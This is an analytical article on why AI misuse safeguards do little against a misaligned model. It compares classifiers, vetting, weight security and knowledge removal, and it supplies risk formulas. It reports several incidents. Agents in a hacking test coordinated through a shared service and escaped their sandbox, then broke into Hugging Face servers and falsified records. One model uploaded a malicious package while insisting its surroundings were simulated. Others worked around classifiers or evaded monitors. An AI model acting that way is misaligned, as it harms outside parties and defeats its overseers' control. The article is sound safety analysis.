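The cause was a setting intended for internal use, which turned off logging as well as blocking, so the slower checks that look for misuse afterwards had nothing to examine. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers in its CB-1 category.

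Once it knew of the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors and staff had typed on the platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them.
- Another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming.
- Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random.

They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served either a harmful or a legitimate purpose. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

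The review is fairly strong evidence that nobody openly asked for help with a weapon, but weaker evidence that no careful expert disguised such a request. In its August post on Fable 5, Anthropic warned that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

Anthropic also corrected its February estimate of the risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web. The February report had not considered the feedback platforms. The correction applies to chemical and biological weapons of known types, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had found no sign of harm, but it now thought it more likely that there were other gaps it did not know about.

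In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. These included Claude Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks without biology classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes. Mowshowitz argues that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had found a route that had no classifiers, rather than a jailbreak.

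Such a route can matter as much as making the classifiers much worse. In the invented example, 4 of the 200 novices get past the safeguards. If 4 others work for a vendor whose traffic nobody filters, the model adds twice as many successes, but a red team attacking the public version would get the same results as before.

### When the weights are public

Publishing the weights gives everyone a way around the safeguards. Like someone who steals the weights, anyone who downloads them gets a copy that has no classifiers and whose refusals are easy to undo. In the example, s becomes 1 and the ceiling drops from 2.6 percent to 0.15 percent, the same as without any safeguards.

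The developer can still try to make the model itself worse at causing harm. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The weights became public in November, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. One likely reason is that attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing and debugging it.

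Removing knowledge has an advantage over refusal training because an attacker can't recover the knowledge just by getting the model to stop refusing, though someone with suitable data could still train the model on the missing material. A single test score doesn't show how much the model would help a real attacker, but Moonshot could hardly cite a score of 81 percent as evidence that the model can't help.

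Open models can also raise the misuse ceiling for other developers. Uplift depends on what an attacker could use instead, so a company can more easily justify releasing a hacking model once an equally capable one is free to download. The company's release then adds little risk, even though the total risk is higher than before the open model appeared.

### Novices, expert teams and states

A model can be below the misuse ceiling for one kind of attacker and above it for another, because attackers differ in how much they gain from the model and how easily they get past its safeguards. A novice gains a lot from clear instructions for making a known weapon, but may give up after a week of blocked requests and closed accounts. A state laboratory may already know how to make that weapon. It gains more from a model that can do the work of rare experts in developing a new one, and it can pay for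 months of attacks on the classifiers or try to steal the weights.

Suppose five well-funded teams try to build a weapon each year, and the developer again accepts at most 0.1 additional successes. Without safeguards, the model could add up to 2 percentage points to each team's chance of success. If safeguards stop half the teams, it could add up to 4. That doubles the ceiling, whereas stopping 49 of 50 novices raised it fiftyfold. A new weapon might also do much more damage than a known one, in which case the developer should accept fewer successes, which would lower the ceiling further.

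Anthropic assumes that its models make little difference to well-funded groups that want known weapons, since those groups could make them anyway. Mowshowitz objects that this is nearly true by definition, and that making the work much easier still matters. Mowshowitz also reports that the company's estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from new weapons range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest, so the range is too wide to place the ceiling precisely for these attackers.

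Anthropic's severity scale scores skill with language models separately from skill in biology or hacking, because a jailbreak may help experts in a field and yet be hard for them to use. A lone biologist may be bad at jailbreaking, but a team can recruit someone who is good at it, so a test of how long the average user would need to jailbreak a model is a poor guide to how long a team would need.

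Evidence from real attacks is limited. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, almost all of it involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are weaker than Fable 5. The Associated Press (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked all the malicious activity it identified. Fable 5's safeguards may have kept attackers away, but the model was available for only part of that period, and the weaker models may have been good enough for most attackers. The report also can't include anyone Anthropic failed to detect, and a state has more ways to hide its activity than most criminals do.

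Safety policies therefore require more protection at higher thresholds, where the attackers of concern are more capable. Anthropic has to stop people with a basic technical education at CB-1 and well-funded teams at CB-2. OpenAI says the safeguards on Astra, which reached the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity, must robustly prevent malicious users from attacking even well-defended systems. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. For models that can automate much of AI research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a still higher standard for the whole industry. In Mowshowitz's summary, no user or team of users should be able to significantly increase the risk of catastrophe, and neither should a thief who steals the weights, even with help from insiders with high levels of access.

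## Why do these safeguards leave a misaligned model's own capabilities in place?

Misuse safeguards control what people can get out of a model, but a misaligned model can cause harm without being asked. In the earlier example of falsified safety research, an employee asks an agent to test a new model for dangerous behavior, and the agent deletes the evidence it finds and reports that the new model is harmless. The employee is honest, the request is ordinary, and nothing in the report would help anyone build a weapon.

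### Each safeguard against the falsified report

Customer vetting would not have helped, because the employee would pass any check of identity or purpose. The developer learns nothing about the model's intentions from such checks. Vetting can even leave a misaligned model with fewer restrictions, since developers relax safeguards for the customers they trust most, as Anthropic does for the partners who use Mythos 5.

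Access restrictions limit which abilities a customer can use, but the model still has the abilities they block. A misaligned Fable 5 could try to use its hacking skills during an ordinary programming job. Restricting the customer's access to those skills would not prevent this, though a classifier might detect it.

Misuse classifiers detect the kinds of content that the developer trained them to detect, which do not include falsified test reports or many other things a misaligned model might do. Anthropic's August Risk Report, in a list reproduced by Mowshowitz, gives eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. These include planting a hidden flaw in code to help a later misaligned model, poisoning the training data of future models, and deliberately doing poor safety research. A classifier would find no dangerous content in the poor research, because the harm comes from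 what the model left out.

A developer could also train its classifiers to detect AI research, as Anthropic did with those that screen Fable 5's customers. But Anthropic's own researchers want the model to do AI research, so the same classifier would block legitimate work along with sabotage.

A later review of the records might show that the agent had deleted evidence. But the usual penalties for misuse are a warning, a suspension or a ban. Closing the account would shut out an innocent employee, and the same model would keep working for everyone else.

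Refusal training is the one misuse safeguard that changes the model itself. But it teaches the model how to respond to harmful requests, and the agent received a harmless one. A model could refuse every question about pathogens and still falsify a test report. OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra therefore provide little evidence about what Astra would do without being asked.

A developer also can't count refusal training as an independent barrier against a misaligned model. Refusal training relies on the model to turn down a criminal's request for help, so if the model itself is the adversary, the developer would be relying on it to restrain itself.

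Refusal training that stops nine out of ten harmful acts in tests may not reduce the risk from a misaligned model by the same proportion. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 percent chance that its model has harmful aims. Multiplying that by the one act in ten that gets through would put the risk at 0.1 percent, but the tests may have measured a model that shared the developer's aims. A model with harmful aims might behave well in tests and ignore its training later. Refusals could then fail whenever the model has harmful aims, leaving the risk at 1 percent. Training may well make harmful aims less likely, but a developer whose 1 percent estimate already includes that effect can't count it again.

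### The risk from the model's own actions

A pair of formulas makes the difference easier to see. In the earlier example of novices and biological weapons, the number of successes a model adds each year was

added successes = N × s × d

where N is the number of people who try, s is the share who get past the safeguards, and d is how much the model's full help raises each one's chance of success. For a catastrophe that the model causes by itself, a rough equivalent is

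R = a × b × c

where a is the chance that the model has harmful aims, b is the chance that it could succeed if nobody intervened, and c is the share of the harm that nobody stops in time.

With invented values of 1 percent for a, 10 percent for b and 50 percent for c, the risk from the model's own actions is 0.05 percent, or 1 in 2,000. Suppose the developer improves its jailbreak defenses so that 1 novice in 2,500 gets past them instead of 1 in 50. Novices then add one-fiftieth as many successes, but the risk from the model's own actions does not change, because s does not appear in the second formula. Vetting and access restrictions don't change it either, since they reduce only the number of dangerous people who can use the model and what those people can get from it.

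The two ceilings respond just as differently. The developer in the example accepts at most 0.1 added successes a year from novices. Suppose it also accepts at most a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe caused by the model itself. With a and c unchanged, the highest acceptable value of b is

b_max = 0.001 / (a × c) = 0.001 / (0.01 × 0.5) = 20 percent

| | 1 novice in 50 gets past the safeguards | 1 novice in 2,500 gets past them |
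|---|---|---|
| Successes added per year, if the model raises a novice's chance to 2 percent | about 0.08 | about 0.0015 |
| Highest acceptable chance of success for a novice with the model | 2.6 percent | 100 percent |
| Risk from the model's own actions | 0.05 percent | 0.05 percent |
| Highest acceptable chance that the model could succeed by itself | 20 percent | 20 percent |

With the better defenses, the misuse ceiling for novices disappears, so the risk from novices no longer limits how capable a released model can be. Only 0.08 novices a year would be expected to get past the safeguards, and the developer would stay within its limit even if the model guaranteed each of them success. The loss-of-control ceiling has not changed, and a developer that looked only at its jailbreak results could release a model that exceeds it.

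The numbers in the second formula are also harder to obtain. A red team can attack the safeguards many times and count how often it gets through, so the developer has some basis for estimating s. The 1 percent for harmful aims instead reflects the developer's uncertainty about a single model. It does not mean that 1 copy in 100 is dangerous. All copies have the same weights, so if one has harmful aims, the others probably do too, at least in similar situations. More copies therefore don't provide more independent evidence.

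The developer also cannot assume that a, b and c will change independently as models improve, because the skills that help a model succeed may also help it hide what it is doing. If a more capable model raised b from 10 to 20 percent and c from 50 to 75 percent, the risk would triple to 0.15 percent, even though the model was no more likely to have harmful aims.

Anthropic's August report splits misalignment risk into similar factors, in more detail. Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, which is true by definition but helps only if someone can measure the factors. The same objection applies to the simpler formula, which can't show whether the true risk is closer to 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 20. It does show which evidence would change the estimate, and that evidence doesn't include a count of failed jailbreaks.

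### A separate case for safety

Misuse safeguards might stop a misaligned model in some cases, but they don't give developers a general reason to think it is safe. For example, an output classifier might block the model from sending an accomplice instructions for growing a pathogen. But a developer can't infer from the classifier's success against jailbreakers that the model has acceptable aims, that it would fail if it tried to cause a catastrophe, or that someone would stop it in time. The developer needs separate evidence for at least one of these.

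OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates the two arguments in this way. Against malicious users, a developer can argue that they won't get the model to help, that monitors will catch them before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. Against a misaligned model, OpenAI lists other arguments:

- The model can't carry out the necessary tasks by itself.
- It applies human values reliably, even in new situations and without instructions.
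- It follows instructions reliably, and those instructions rule out the harmful actions.
- People and other AI systems oversee its actions well enough to prevent harm.
- It lacks the permissions or connections it would need.

Trust in the customers does not appear among these arguments. OpenAI does allow that resistance to jailbreaks and monitoring of usage can supplement them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy makes a similar distinction. The company wants developers to show that using a product or stealing model weights will not make people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with known chemical or biological weapons, and that AI systems will not carry out sabotage. The measures it suggests against sabotage include reviewing the code that models write, dividing up their access inside the company, and gathering evidence that they are not inclined to deceive, but not customer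 vetting or jailbreak defenses.

The argument about misalignment also developed later. Anthropic had relied on misuse safeguards for five months when Bowman and colleagues published their pilot report on sabotage in October 2025. The company's policy would eventually require it to argue that it had reduced the risk from a model's own goals to an acceptable level. Bowman and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had never prepared a complete argument of this kind, and that they knew of none from any other leading developer. Their pilot was roughly a first attempt, based on evidence about Claude Opus 4's goals, its ability to carry out complex sabotage undetected, and the safeguards on its behavior.

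Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, but with the higher misalignment rating from August. Cybersecurity incidents had led to that rating by making the company less certain about how its models behave, and the biology classifiers could not reduce that uncertainty.

### Use inside the company

The agent that falsified the report was working inside the company, where the safeguards on public products often don't apply. In its policy, Anthropic tells developers of models that can automate much of AI research to account for internal tools that have fewer restrictions than their products.

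Developers have good reasons to use fewer safeguards inside the company. Researchers have to see what a model can do without safeguards to find out how dangerous it is. OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities on a version that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals. Classifiers also interrupt legitimate work, and a company knows its employees far better than its customers.

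These reasons concern misuse, and even for misuse the exceptions can go wrong. The Next Web reported that classifiers were missing on Anthropic's feedback platforms. A misaligned model can be more dangerous in internal use than in public release. A customer's chatbot may be able to do little except write text, but an agent that helps build the next model may be able to change the company's code, prepare training data and start programs on its computers. Each of these abilities raises b, the chance that a misaligned model could succeed.

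Anthropic expects opportunities for sabotage to appear first inside major AI companies, where a model could influence its successors' training and the evidence about whether they are safe. Six of the eight dangers in its August report begin in the company's own systems. The other two involve research at rival developers and decisions in major governments.

A model also acts before any employee uses it for real work. During much of its training, it attempts tasks in simulated environments and learns from the results. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it paused its riskier training environments for unreleased models for several weeks. It built a new classifier to monitor the environments and kept some closed until staff could review them by hand. It is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

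Failures during testing show why such measures are necessary. Mowshowitz counts 141,006 occasions in one Anthropic evaluation when the model had unintended internet access. In three incidents, it hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. The incidents show that a model can damage outside systems before it has any customers for the developer to vet or ban. They don't prove that the model had harmful aims, because a hacking test is supposed to make a model hack.

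OpenAI's framework therefore requires some safeguards for internal use. A model with "High" cybersecurity capability needs safeguards against misuse before external deployment and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI explains that a model that can act alone for long periods and evade its restrictions or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. For "High" biological capability, the framework requires misuse safeguards and security but has no equivalent rule for internal use.

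METR also kept its study of agents inside four leading companies separate from public releases. It examined whether the most capable internal models of February and March 2026 could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the models plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against attempts to find it and shut it down. These questions did not depend on how well the companies' products resisted jailbreaks.

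While Anthropic was keeping Claude Mythos Preview from the general public in April, its staff used the model heavily for coding, generating data and other agentic work, according to the company's risk assessment from that month. Anthropic had observed that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, though the company did not think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm. The restriction kept the model away from criminals but still let it work on Anthropic's code.

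### Model 2

The internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2 has no outside customers, and the company has no current plans to release it. Axios reported in August that staff use Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation.

Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, most clearly on tasks from Anthropic's own work. One test asks models to find the cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8 percent of them, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz. The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, more than Mythos 5, so a lead of a few points on this test may not mean much. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85 percent would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. On a broader capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month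 of progress.

Anthropic told Axios that it didn't release Model 2 because the model is one of many exploratory versions that the company routinely trains and evaluates but doesn't intend to release.

Some outsiders suspect that Anthropic considers the model dangerous. Mowshowitz thinks it may be highly specialized for internal tasks, but also suggests it may be too capable to release, because it could do harm or help others advance faster. The Spanish technology site Xataka states as fact, in *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos*, that Anthropic judged the model too powerful for the public. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), attributes the decision not to release the model to concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity.

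Neither Xataka nor the OECD summary quotes Anthropic saying it held Model 2 back because of misalignment. Anthropic did raise its estimate of misalignment risk in the same report that disclosed Model 2, which may explain why readers connected the two. Xataka also reports that Anthropic did not find Model 2 worse aligned than Mythos 5, which it had already released to partners. This fits the company's explanation better than it fits the misalignment theory. It doesn't rule out concern about hacking or about helping competitors, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's motives.

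According to Xataka, Anthropic skipped some of its usual tests of Model 2 because it did not intend to release the model. It did review the model before wide internal use, and first tried it in parts of the company with better controls. Mowshowitz welcomes that review but notes that it was much shorter than the one before a public release, and that most of its evidence came from earlier versions of the model. Mowshowitz argues that the main review should come before internal use if that is where the greatest danger lies. Anthropic's policy provides a later check by requiring its Risk Reports to cover internal models that pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

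Whatever Anthropic's reason for withholding Model 2, keeping a model inside the company is the strictest access restriction possible. Outside customers can't misuse Model 2 unless they steal it, so for them s is close to zero. If the model were misaligned, withholding it would also make interfering with other AI developers or governments harder. But it could still tamper with Anthropic's safety research or its successors' training data, because Anthropic's staff have given it work in both areas.

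## Can any misuse safeguard also restrain a misaligned model?

Some misuse safeguards can also restrain a misaligned model. A classifier that blocks hacking can block it whether a criminal asked for it or the model started it on its own. The best evidence comes from incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026. Their models had broken into other organizations' computers during hacking tests, which ran without the classifiers that protect the companies' products.

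### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must exploit a flaw in software and retrieve a secret string as proof. Each copy of a model worked as an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. OpenAI left its product classifiers off to see the models' full ability.

Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. The agents were supposed to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages in a shared service that supplied them with software packages. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93 percent were among the 198 that OpenAI's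 models had never solved.

Agents also used previously unknown flaws in the package service to reach the internet, where they found login credentials of users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used the credentials and further flaws to run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and download four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown attacker.

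The agents had already worked out the test's secret strings, but they expected the scoring software to also check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI's version did not do. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Nobody had asked them to, and some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized. OpenAI calls the behavior misaligned. It grew out of attempts to pass the test, but some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

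### The evidence for OpenAI's statement

On September 1, OpenAI wrote that it believed its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. Its evidence is in a technical report it had published six days earlier. After the incident, OpenAI found that its cybersecurity classifiers would have flagged the high-risk outputs from ExploitGym as unsafe. It also ran the test with the standing instructions and surrounding software of its coding product, Codex, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task to less than 1 percent of its previous level. An automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI examined.

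Of these protections, only the classifiers are misuse safeguards. The Codex instructions tell the model to stay within set limits, and the reviewer is meant to catch a model that exceeds them. OpenAI's statement therefore relies partly on measures against misalignment.

OpenAI did this testing itself and calls the results for Codex and the reviewer preliminary. The three outside researchers behind METR's investigation spent six days at the company, but their job did not include confirming the claims in OpenAI's report. The technical report also makes a weaker claim than the later statement, that the safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. Detection prevents an attack only if something then stops it. The classifiers in OpenAI's products do block requests, but the Codex instructions might not have been enough alone. If they had cut participation evenly to 1 percent, about 7 of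 the 700 agents would still have joined the attack, and a single agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others.

The result for the classifiers also doesn't show that they can recognize when a model exceeds its instructions. OpenAI had asked the models to hack, so a classifier that blocks hacking would have protected Hugging Face but stopped the authorized test too.

An episode from May is closer to a model doing harm unasked. During training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it could not open. It tried to break into the package service to get internet access, but failed. A classifier that checked only the request would not have flagged it. To catch the attempted break-in, the classifier would have had to recognize it from the agent's actions.

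### Anthropic's review of its own tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins by Claude models that the company found after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic later found a fourth case in transcripts its first search had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, Claude was working on an outside company's hacking exercise and had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

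Anthropic is most concerned about the case involving Mythos 5. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic first took this as a sign of an honest mistake, but later concluded that the model had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real.

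Anthropic then ran the cybersecurity classifiers from three of its public models on the three original cases. Every classifier flagged every case almost immediately, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Anthropic therefore also ran the classifiers on the model's actions alone, without the instructions. Each classifier still flagged more than 40 percent of the steps in each case, including many from before the model reached the internet. In Anthropic's products, one flagged step is enough to end a session.

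This is better evidence than OpenAI's, because it separates what the model did from what people asked it to do. But the models were doing hacking exercises from the start, so the result doesn't show how reliably the classifiers would catch an agent that began hacking halfway through an ordinary programming job.

The misuse classifiers even did better than two tools that Anthropic had built to catch misbehaving models. One, called auto mode, blocks dangerous actions in the company's coding product. It would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions but only 7 percent of an internal research model's, perhaps because auto mode's instructions were to allow the normal steps of a hacking exercise. The other tool, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because the reviewing model also believed Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated. When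 Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning from the record, the figure rose to about 50 percent. Because a classifier that blocks nearly all hacking doesn't try to judge whether an action is permitted, a bad excuse doesn't mislead it the way it can mislead a monitor that does.

Such strictness also hinders defenders. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news account of the July attack, reports that when Hugging Face tried to investigate it with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards could not distinguish the company's staff from attackers. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight Chinese model on its own computers.

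Anthropic reduces or removes these classifiers outside hacking tests too, for some early-access partners and for the partners who use Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute also tested Mythos 5 without these safeguards and deliberately gave it access to the live internet, where it took unauthorized actions.

Anthropic considers hacking tests unusually likely to produce this behavior because they reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and because evaluators run them many thousands of times. The classifiers are therefore often off when a model is especially likely to attack something it shouldn't. OpenAI paused some training after the July incident and introduced new monitoring requirements, but it still measures hacking ability without classifiers that block hacking.

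### Weight security

Developers also protect their models' weights, partly to stop thieves from misusing the models. Of the misuse safeguards, this one most clearly applies to a misaligned model too, because a thief and a model trying to escape would both have to move the weights off the developer's computers. Anthropic now says its security must address the risk of its own models "hacking out" of its systems. It has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold the weights, and its computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default. OpenAI encrypts the versions of Astra it saves during development.

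Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and the only available connection carries 100 kilobytes a second. Either a spy or the model itself would need nearly four months to copy them out, and the developer would have that long to notice.

However, a model can start from a better position than a thief. A thief has to break into the company, while an agent that writes the company's code already has an account there and has information about how some of its systems work. The agents in the July incident could not connect to the internet directly, so they went through a service that could. Some later gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's research clusters. They were trying to pass a test rather than take model weights, but similar barriers protect the weights.

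A misaligned model may also not need to leave the company's computers. Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview listed two separate risks: a model that copies itself out of the company, and a model that keeps running inside it without permission. Keeping the weights from leaving does little about the second risk, because that model would be using the company's own copy on the company's own computers.

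### Narrower access

Restricting access can reduce the number of places where a misaligned model could do harm. OpenAI restricted Astra's internal deployment at first, then made the model more widely available to staff as a coding agent. If Astra had been misaligned, it would have had fewer opportunities to do harm during the restricted period.

But limiting a model to a few customers does not always make its release safe. Far fewer people used Mythos Preview because it was restricted to organizations that maintain important software, but if a misaligned model hid a flaw in such software, the flaw could spread to many computers.

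What a misaligned model can itself access matters more than who can use it. At OpenAI, many research tasks shared a single login for the package service, and agents used it to set up their first message board. OpenAI has removed that login from new research work. This is also an access restriction, but it limits the agents' permissions rather than the customers', and a developer with excellent rules for customers could still lack it.

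### Removing dangerous knowledge

Knowledge that a model never learned is missing wherever the model runs, even where classifiers are off. A model that does not know how to grow a pathogen can't teach a novice to do it or do it itself. In the earlier formulas, removing this knowledge lowers both d, the help a novice gets, and b, the model's own chance of success. This raises both ceilings because it restores part of the inability argument.

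It is hard to remove enough knowledge. Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro cancelled only about a sixth of the new model's improvement on a hacking test. A model with internet access can also look up knowledge it lacks. During the July incident, agents found a published method for exploiting a recent flaw and adapted it to take control of the machine they were on. To sabotage safety research, a misaligned model would mainly need knowledge of AI research, which its developer wants it to have.

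### Refusals and the model's own conduct

Training a model to refuse harmful requests might also make it less willing to do similar harm unasked. Some agents in the July incident declined to join. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the activity clearly unethical. Another agent had doubts and waited, but went ahead after taking a fellow agent's message as authorization. Agents with the same weights could evidently reach different decisions, so a developer could not rely on this reluctance.

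Anthropic's tests suggest that refusing misuse and staying within limits are partly separate traits. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse, but less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. In simulated programming tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, Mythos 5.1 never tried to get out, while Opus 5 tried in 15 percent of runs. In a simulated hacking exercise, the two models took a severely harmful action at similar rates, 33 and 31 percent of runs. Ranking these models by how well they refused misuse would have given a developer little information about which was more likely to exceed its limits.

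### Harm outside the listed topics

The classifiers did well on the Anthropic cases because hacking is one of the things they detect. Even within hacking, Fable 5.1's safeguards allow some activities, such as searching source code for vulnerabilities, which every customer can do. A misaligned model could find a serious flaw during such a search and leave it out of its report.

Other misconduct falls outside the dangerous areas. In one simulated training task, Mythos 5 had to buy a ticket. It noted that using a colleague's credit card without clear authorization might be misuse, then used the card anyway because it was in a sandbox. A classifier for weapons and hacking isn't designed to flag a ticket purchase or the falsified safety research described earlier.

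Adding topics to the list would not help a classifier catch the ticket purchase. The classifier would have to judge whether the model was doing what its user had authorized, which is a different task from recognizing dangerous content. OpenAI also treats these as different tasks. For Astra, it names malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model as separate routes to severe harm, and it added a monitor for unauthorized actions on top of its misuse classifiers.

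### Models that work against the safeguard

Replaying old records through a classifier can't show how a model would react to being blocked, because the models in these incidents had no classifiers to avoid. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with auto mode switched on, the model often responded to a block by trying a similar action with only fairly simple changes. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use also found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers, apparently to finish the user's task. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

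Jailbreak tests only partly cover this problem, because they measure how hard it is for an outsider to get a model's help without being stopped by the classifier. A misaligned model has advantages over an outsider. It writes much of the text that the classifier checks, and it can divide a plan into steps that each look harmless. If it works inside the company, it may also be able to interfere with the computers that run the classifier. OpenAI warns developers in its technical report to expect attacks on the controls themselves.

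Agents in the July incident tried to hide some of what they had done from the software that scored them. METR found small falsifications of the agents' own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts it checked. By contrast, Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in its four cases, so those cases are good evidence that misuse classifiers can stop a reckless model that doesn't try to hide, but much weaker evidence that they can stop one that plans to evade them.

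### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Against misuse | Against the model's own actions |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Turns down harmful requests, unless someone finds a jailbreak | May make the model less willing to do similar harm, but relies on the model to restrain itself |
| Misuse classifiers | Block dangerous requests and answers on listed topics | Can block the same content when the model produces it unasked, if they are on and the model doesn't evade them; miss sabotage that looks like ordinary work |
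| Access restrictions | Limit who can use the model and which abilities they can reach | Give the model fewer places to act; do little inside the company unless they also limit the model's own permissions |
| Customer vetting | Keeps out some dangerous people and makes it harder to return after a ban | Does almost nothing, except make it harder for the model to find a willing accomplice |
| Weight security | Keeps thieves from getting a copy without safeguards | Makes it harder for the model to copy itself out; does not prevent harm from inside the company |
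| Removing dangerous knowledge | Makes the model less helpful to an attacker, even after a jailbreak or theft | Makes the model less able to do the same kind of harm, unless it can look up what it lacks; leaves the skills for research sabotage in place |

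## What keeps the risk of loss of control low at present?

The risk is low mostly because current models have limited capabilities. Anthropic rates the risk of a catastrophe from its models' misalignment as low, and METR agreed after reviewing that judgment in October 2026. But METR thinks the main reason is that the models are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it gives less credit to their training or the safeguards around them. If METR is right, the risk will rise as models improve unless developers find another way to keep it low.

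### What a developer can claim about a misaligned model

For every plausible way a misaligned model could cause severe harm, at least one of the five claims in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has to hold. OpenAI suggests evidence for each claim, but each kind of evidence has a weakness.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability to act alone | It fails tests of the long, undirected tasks that the harm would require | The model does badly on purpose, or the tests miss an easier route |
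| It has good values | Red teams try to provoke harmful or deceptive actions and fail, and records of past use show no serious lapses | The model recognizes tests and behaves better in them |
| It follows instructions | In large-scale use or realistic tests, it consistently does what users want, without lying to them or trying to escape | The instructions do not rule out every harmful action |
| Oversight catches harm | Monitors detect a model that a red team has trained to be as hostile as possible, and people act on the warnings in time | The real model is better at hiding than the red team's |
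| It lacks the means to act | Red teams fail to break the sandbox or get around the limits on the model's permissions | The sandbox has an unknown flaw, or staff later give the model more access |

Only the claim about acting alone is an inability argument, so it would hold even if the model had harmful aims and nobody was watching. OpenAI lists no safeguards for this claim because it depends on a test result.

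A model that lacks the means to act is different from one that lacks the capability, even though neither can do the harm. A sandbox that withholds the means is a protection, and it can fail while the model stays the same, as it did in the Hugging Face incident.

The other claims often depend on the model's limits as well. OpenAI suggests "canary" tests, in which a model tries to break weaker versions of the company's security controls. If it can't break the weak version, it probably can't break the real one. That is good evidence for the sandbox, but it depends on the model's hacking ability, so the test has to be repeated for every stronger model. Monitoring has the same problem, because a monitor that catches today's model may miss one that is better at hiding.

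When OpenAI published this list in April 2025, it wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. It expected to soon need safeguards it could rely on.

### Anthropic's assessments

Anthropic has made several of these claims together. Its ratings became less reassuring over ten months:

| Published | Main models | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
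| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
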